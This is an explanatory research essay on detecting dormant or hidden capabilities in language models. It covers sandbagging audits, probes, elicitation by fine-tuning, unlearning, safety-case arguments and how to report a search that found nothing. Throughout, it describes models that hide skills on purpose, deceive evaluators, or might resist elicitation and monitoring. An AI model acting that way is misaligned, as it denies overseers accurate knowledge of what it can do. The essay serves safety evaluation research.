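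The probes did better than the transcripts on the model that hid the most. The auditors didn't act on the probes' results because they couldn't tell whether the probes had detected deception or something else. Their doubts were reasonable, because a habit of using double negatives was enough to trigger the probes. MacDiarmid and colleagues' classifiers had done far better, but those researchers already knew what they were looking for.

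Fine-tuning on a single correct example brought out the full performance of both models that were hiding their abilities. The auditors ran out of time before they could try it on the second model's hidden skill, so that result came after the audit. But a rise in performance doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The second model improved by about 35 points on the hacking exercises, although its real ability was only 13 points above what it had shown. The rest of the gain presumably came from what the example taught it or helped it to do. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it is easier to bring out a hidden skill than to find out whether there was one.

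After the game, the researchers tried two more methods. Sparse autoencoders found suspicious features in the models that were hiding their skill, such as one for acknowledging possible errors. But in the original model, which hid nothing, the most active feature on the tests was one for refusing unethical requests, which an auditor might have mistaken for a sign of hiding. The other method adds random noise to the weights, in the hope of disturbing whatever holds performance back. On average, the best result with noise was 9% higher than normal on tests where a model was hiding its skill, and 4% higher where it wasn't. The results varied too much to show whether a model was hiding its skill in any single case.

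The most informative case on whether a capability is absent is one of the benign models, a small model that looked like a large one and so lacked the skills the auditors expected. The auditors, a team of specialists with full access to the weights, wrongly concluded that it was hiding those skills and put the probability at 95%. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence because the rules of the game rewarded it.

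The team that prepared the models had to keep every benign model within five points of its original performance on the tests in the game. Taylor and colleagues explain that this rule would have been unnecessary if anyone had a reliable way to verify that a model had really lost a capability. Nobody did, so a benign model that had got worse might also have been hiding its skill.

### What a clean result is worth

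None of these studies gives dependable error rates. Fine-tuning brought out the hidden skill in both models tested, but a method that misses 78% of hidden skills would still have about a 5% chance of finding both. Taylor and colleagues say their ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few for statistical guarantees.

False alarms make a clean result less valuable, as well as a suspicious one. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that a capability is dormant or absent. Her probe gives the all-clear to half of the models in which it is dormant and to 60% of those in which it is absent. After an all-clear, the probability that the capability is dormant is

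(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 45%

She has learned almost nothing. If fine-tuning finds nothing in 10% of the dormant cases and 80% of the absent ones, the same calculation gives an 11% chance that the capability is dormant. These rates are invented, but the studies rank the methods in the same order. Retraining found knowledge that linear probes had missed in RMU models, and Deeb and Roger's control with invented birthdays produced almost no false alarms.

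*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that tools for reading activations gave no advantage over transcripts, but it studied ordinary behaviour, where the transcript may contain most of the evidence. A dormant capability leaves no evidence in the transcript, so internal tools have more to add, as probes did in the audit for one of the two models hiding a capability.

Combining the methods is difficult. Reisizadeh and colleagues used their decoders in a new unlearning method, which trains the model until the decoders can no longer recover the answers. Compared with another method designed to withstand retraining, it left 61% less of the exact wording of news articles recoverable after retraining, but only 19% less of the knowledge in them. A decoder used to train a model is also a poor test of that model, because the network may have learned to store the information in a form that the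 decoder can't read.

O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that if a model resists many different attempts to retrain it, it probably has no circuitry for the capability. Unlike the arguments examined so far, this one infers something about the mechanism from the model's response to training, so nobody has to understand the mechanism first. It has the same weakness as every elicitation test, since a method that nobody tried might have succeeded.

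### Whether artificial models can stand in for natural ones

The case for using artificial models is that researchers have no other way to know the right answer. If a natural model has a dormant capability that nobody has managed to draw out, nobody knows it is there, so nobody can count how often a method misses it. Failures on artificial models are also informative, because if a probe misses knowledge that researchers suppressed with a standard method, there is little reason to trust it on a model that doesn't show the knowledge for some unknown reason.

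Successes in these tests are harder to generalize than failures. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by fine-tuning, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. For two of the methods, retraining brought the model back to less than 35% of its original accuracy, which is close to guessing. The same methods had failed on facts from the model's original training. Invented facts are convenient for testing because the model can't have seen them before, but researchers who tested only on them would have greatly overestimated the methods.

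Models trained to hide a skill may be easier or harder to catch than models that decide for themselves to hide one. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models follow a fixed habit and may not be aware that they are underperforming. A model that decided to hide a skill might have to reason about it, and that reasoning could reveal what it was doing. But it might also notice attempts to draw the skill out and resist them, which a model with a fixed habit can't do. Fine-tuning may therefore work less well on such models than it did in the audit.

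Filtered models are the most natural of these examples, because developers train them in the ordinary way and only the text differs. But they lack knowledge rather than a general skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Modelling human behaviour draws on nearly everything people write, and finding vulnerabilities draws on ordinary programming, so no filter could remove either ability without removing most of what makes a language model useful. A method developed to recognise ignorance of virology might be of little use on a model that is merely bad at tracking a value through a long program.

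The released models would nevertheless allow a more direct test than any of these. Researchers could give inspectors a mixture of filtered models and unfiltered models with suppressed knowledge, and ask them to tell the two kinds apart by examining their internals, without any fine-tuning. The inspectors would have to find the dormant capability in all of about 60 independent cases to show, by the 3/n rule, that their method misses no more than 5% of such capabilities. Suppressing the same knowledge 60 times in one model would be cheap, but the cases wouldn't be independent, and training 60 models from scratch would cost far more than most research groups can spend.

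## How much weight the evidence can carry in a safety decision

Companies don't know how often an internal search would miss a dormant capability, but they still have to decide whether to release their models. They can set out their reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses the use of safety cases for AI, dates the method to 1965, when the UK introduced it for the nuclear industry. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of use. AI developers would need to do the same, because further training or new tools can give a model abilities it lacked at release.

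The simplest safety case for an AI model relies on an inability argument, the claim that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried or were asked to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such a case as a list of capability thresholds, with evidence that the model crosses none of them.

### Where mechanistic evidence could enter

According to *Safety Cases*, a developer who makes an inability argument has to support six claims:

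1. Testers have identified ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm.
2. They have designed safe substitute tasks, and a system that fails these could not carry out the harmful plans.
3. The system fails the substitute tasks even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do such tasks.
5. The system will remain incapable for as long as it is in use.
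6. The testers are nearly as good at finding ways to cause harm as the people or systems that might try.

Mechanistic evidence could help with some of these. If an explanation showed that the substitute tasks and the real attack depend on the same mechanism, a model's failure on the tasks would be better evidence that it would fail at the attack. A search of the network might also find a dormant mechanism that fine-tuning had not brought out. But no analysis of a network can show that the testers have thought of every way to misuse it.

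*Safety Cases* discusses interpretability under control and trustworthiness arguments, but not among its inability arguments. A control argument accepts that a model may be dangerous and relies on restrictions. For example, developers might monitor the model's internals for plans to build a weapon and shut it down before it acts on them. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model would not cause harm even though it could. Developers might support this claim by looking for signs that the model is only pretending to be well behaved.

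| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, to show inability | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Interpretability, to support control | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Interpretability, to support trustworthiness | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

An argument rated weak on practicality needs a breakthrough of a kind that has not yet happened in the field, while for one rated moderate, steady progress might be enough. An argument whose maximum strength is rated strong could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own. Four researchers made these ratings in March 2024, using their judgement rather than measurements.

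Capability tests get a weak rating for scalability because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. The most capable models of 2026 already have dangerous capabilities involving security vulnerabilities. Interpretability gets a strong rating because, in principle, it accounts for all of a model's computations. But an inability argument still fails if the model has the capability.

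### What the cyber template relies on

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) detail how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to create an unacceptable cyber risk. They start with the easiest ways to cause harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In their main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled type of attacker.

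Evaluators can't let the model attack real infrastructure, so they use exercises like AISI's, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They first estimate how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. They then test whether a non-expert using the model, or the model working as an agent, reaches the apprentice's score.

The evidence about the model in this template comes from such tests. Expert opinion and independent reviews help show that the evaluators chose suitable tasks and tried hard enough to elicit the capability. Goemans and colleagues rely on fine-tuning to rule out sandbagging. They argue that a model could evade fine-tuning only after a sudden jump in ability, which evaluators might notice by comparing models of different sizes. They accept that mathematical proofs could serve as evidence in safety cases generally, but their cyber argument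 doesn't use any.

They also list ways the argument could fail. A hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private database of vulnerabilities the evaluators have never seen. The evaluators' worked examples might also be a poor fit for the model, so that fine-tuning fails even though the model could solve the tasks in another way. A mechanistic explanation might help with the second problem by revealing a method the examples don't use. It would help less with the first, because a description of the current weights doesn't show what better training data could add.

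The template treats each claim as simply true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could give each one a probability. Suppose that each of the six claims in the standard inability argument is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others. The chance that all six are true is then

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

If mechanistic evidence raised confidence in one claim to 99%, confidence that all the claims are true would rise to only about 77%. If one of the claims were false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

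### How developers have used internal analysis

In 2024 Anthropic wrote that the cleanest argument for the safety of current models was probably that they couldn't cause a catastrophe. Its policy at the time was to run early-warning tests for each dangerous capability. If a model didn't trigger them, that result in effect served as the argument that it lacked the capability. Internal analysis was used only at the next stage, in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a set of hypothetical safety cases for a future model that has triggered the tests. Its developers can no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, so they have to show that it won't sabotage their work or deceive them.

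In the sketch based on interpretability, the developers train sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model. They identify features connected with deception and harmful plans, and end a session if the most worrying ones become active. They also use the model's internals to check their capability tests. They tell the model either that it is being tested before release or that it is talking to a real person with nobody monitoring, and adjust features connected with truth so that it behaves as if it believed what it was told. If it scores no higher when it seems to believe that nobody is monitoring, they have some evidence that it wasn't sandbagging.

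That experiment could strengthen an inability argument by making one explanation for a poor score less likely. The model might still have failed because of a bad prompt or a missing tool. Anthropic acknowledges that the adjustment might also produce such unusual activity that the model behaves oddly.

The sketch also includes a plan for features that the autoencoders miss. The developers measure how many examples in the training text it takes to plant a hidden behaviour, and how many an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If the numbers are 250 and 50, a random fifth of the training text would contain about 50 of the planted examples, so an autoencoder trained on somewhat more than a fifth should learn the feature. The developers assume that a harmful behaviour needs at least as many examples to arise naturally as to be planted on purpose.

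This is one of the few attempts to say how much data a search must cover, but it wouldn't work well for security vulnerabilities. A model can combine ordinary programming skills to find a flaw, so there may be no distinctive set of examples to count. Even for sabotage, Anthropic says that missing features seem hard to deal with and none of its sketches fully succeeds.

Anthropic analysed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to study its alignment, according to the model's 2025 system card, a report on its safety testing. Researchers suppressed activity connected with recognising a test and checked whether the model then behaved worse. The company relied on behavioural evaluations to assess dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2026 assessment of Astra's cyber capability also used tests.

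### What finding nothing does to the probability

If a developer did use an internal search to argue that a capability was absent, the strength of the evidence would depend on three numbers. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the model has the capability. Let c be the chance that its mechanism, if there is one, lies in the part of the network examined, and d the chance that researchers would recognise it there. If the search never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing the probability is

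π(1 − cd) / (π(1 − cd) + 1 − π)

Suppose that researchers start at 30%, examine 70% of the network and would recognise the mechanism nine times out of ten. The search would then miss the capability with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, and the result is

(0.3 × 0.37) / (0.3 × 0.37 + 0.7) ≈ 14%

With 30% coverage, the probability that the model has the capability would fall only to 24%. With complete coverage it would still be 4%, because the researchers would fail to recognise one mechanism in ten. To lower it to 1%, the search would have to catch the capability in about 98% of the models that have it.

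The 14% depends on several assumptions, and the next table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 14% |
| The probability before the search was 90% | 77% |
| The mechanism had only a 20% chance of being in the part examined | 26% |
| Researchers would recognise it only half the time | 22% |
| It has two separate halves, and researchers must see both | 19% |
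| Fine-tuning would supply the capability to 5% of models that lack it | 18% |

The starting probability matters most. For a language model that programs well, 30% would be too low a starting probability that it can find vulnerabilities, because it already has most of the necessary skills. Researchers can get a better starting figure from the model's training data and from behavioural evaluations, but they have to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

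Coverage is hard to measure in the form the calculation needs. An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance could have far less than a 70% chance of including a rare mechanism. The calculation also assumes that the mechanism is in one place rather than made up of ordinary parts spread through the network.

The detection rate has to come from tests on models whose capabilities are known. If researchers found the mechanism in 18 of 20 such models, their best estimate would be 90%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as 72%. Using 72% instead of 90% would raise the final probability from 14% to about 18%. The probability could be higher still if natural capabilities are harder to recognise than the ones researchers planted.

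Suppose the search raises false alarms for 20% of the models that lack a mechanism. Finding nothing would then leave the probability at about 17%. The developer would also have to investigate many harmless models, and might be tempted to explain away the alarms.

Finally, the basic calculation leaves out what fine-tuning could add. The 5% in the table is invented, and the real figure could be much higher for a model whose weights are public.

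### From a probability to a decision

*Safety Cases* gives 0.1% as an example of the highest acceptable chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe while it is in use. Suppose a model with the capability would have a 1% chance of causing one, and a model without it would be harmless. Before the search, the risk is 30% of 1%, or 0.3%. Afterwards it is 0.14%, which is still too high. The probability that the model has the capability would need to be below 10%.

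Behavioural evaluation might achieve this more easily. Suppose that fine-tuning fails to bring out the capability in one in ten models that have it, and never creates it in a model that lacks it. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out the capability, the probability that the model has it falls from 30% to about 4%, and the risk falls to 0.04%. If the internal search also finds nothing, and the two methods miss the capability independently of each other, the probability falls to 1.6%.

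But the methods may not be independent. Researchers might use the same examples to fine-tune the model and to choose which features to inspect. Both methods would then miss a capability that those examples don't exercise, and in the worst case the search would leave the probability at 4%. Researchers should therefore design the internal search to catch the cases that fine-tuning is likely to miss.

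These figures are less precise than they may look. Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a numerical risk threshold because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably for the most advanced models. The calculation is more useful for comparing kinds of evidence and finding which assumption a developer's conclusion depends on.

### How to report a search that found nothing

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always state what share of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, which tools they used, and what those tools can't do. The conclusion should then cover only what they examined. Their example of a precise claim is that no deception circuit was found among the parts of the model with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each part contributes to the output. They also want researchers to add behavioural and adversarial tests, and formal verification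 where possible, rather than rely on mechanistic analysis alone.

They also warn that a mechanism missing from an approximation of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or an attribution graph, may be present in the original network. Researchers who searched only the approximation should say so in the report.

A developer might be tempted to write:

> Interpretability analysis confirmed that the model contains no mechanism for finding security vulnerabilities.

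Following these rules, and with invented details, the developer could write instead:

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 8 of the model's 40 layers, and the autoencoders left 30% of the variance in those layers unexplained. The researchers examined the 1,000 features most active on 500 C functions with known memory errors and found none that both distinguished the flawed functions from their repaired versions and changed the model's verdict when altered. They did not examine the other 32 layers, the attention heads, other programming languages or other types of flaw. The same method found the relevant mechanism in 18 of 20 test models known to have one. After 3,000 steps of fine-tuning, the model under study found none of the flaws in 300 new programs.

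The longer version is much more useful to a reader. From the result in its last sentence, a reader can use the 3/n rule to calculate that the success rate is at most about 1% on programs of that kind after that training. The reader can also see that the search covered a fifth of the layers and left out the attention heads, and could reasonably conclude that most of the evidence comes from the fine-tuning test.

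### Whether better tools will change this

Researchers disagree about how much these searches will improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's dangerous tendencies and its cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He argues that users can always look for new jailbreaks, and that developers currently find them only by trial and error. If developers could see inside a model, they might block jailbreaks systematically and describe what dangerous knowledge the model has. He says he would bet strongly on reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, and sets Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

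Amodei said Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put coverage at no more than about 3%. In the example above, a search with 3% coverage would lower the probability only from 30% to 29%. Detecting most problems would also be a lower standard than showing that a particular one is absent. A scan that catches most tumours is useful, but a patient with a clear result may still need other tests.

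AI Frontiers' commentary, published a month after Amodei's essay, takes the opposite view. It argues that large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. The commentary also cites past results in the field, such as a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months examining how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did a single task. When they slightly changed the task's format, the parts of the model they had identified explained its performance less well.

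The argument about length is strong against explanations that people have to read, but weaker against ARC's plan for explanations that only an algorithm uses, although Christiano himself thinks that plan is unlikely to work. The commentary's writer recommends an alternative they work on, representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns across many neurons. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, but suppressing one pattern connected with hacking wouldn't show that the network had no other way to hack.

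Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote a 2025 post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doesn't think research on either internal analysis or behavioural testing is on course to produce highly reliable safeguards for very advanced systems. One reason is that the tools are imperfect, so researchers who find no deception can't be sure they haven't missed it. He still considers interpretability useful as one of several layers of protection, each of which may catch what the others miss. His post is about deception, but the same reasoning applies to a search that finds no dangerous capability.

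Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, would judge a model's alignment from its internals, because a deceptive model can behave well during a test. He would judge its capabilities by fine-tuning, because he thinks models will find that hard to resist. He makes an exception for models that can edit their weights or keep a record of commitments in a database, since these might find resistance much easier. He says he doesn't know what assumption would make a test of how well people understand a model trustworthy.

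Hubinger's position is the most persuasive of these for a small model with a capability that experts can demonstrate. Fine-tuning doesn't require a complete list of features, and it directly tests part of what a claim of inability has to cover. *Safety Cases* is more cautious about fine-tuning. The possible failures it lists include too little training data and a model that solves the task by a method the examples don't show, and neither requires deception.

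Developers also can't fine-tune a model on examples when nobody can write good ones, which may be the case for attacks that no human expert has managed. They would then have to use reinforcement learning, which fails if the model never succeeds at the task. Internal analysis would be most valuable in these cases, since it might reveal a dormant mechanism even if the model had never used it successfully. But a search for one would also be hardest to check, because researchers would have no demonstrations with which to build test models.
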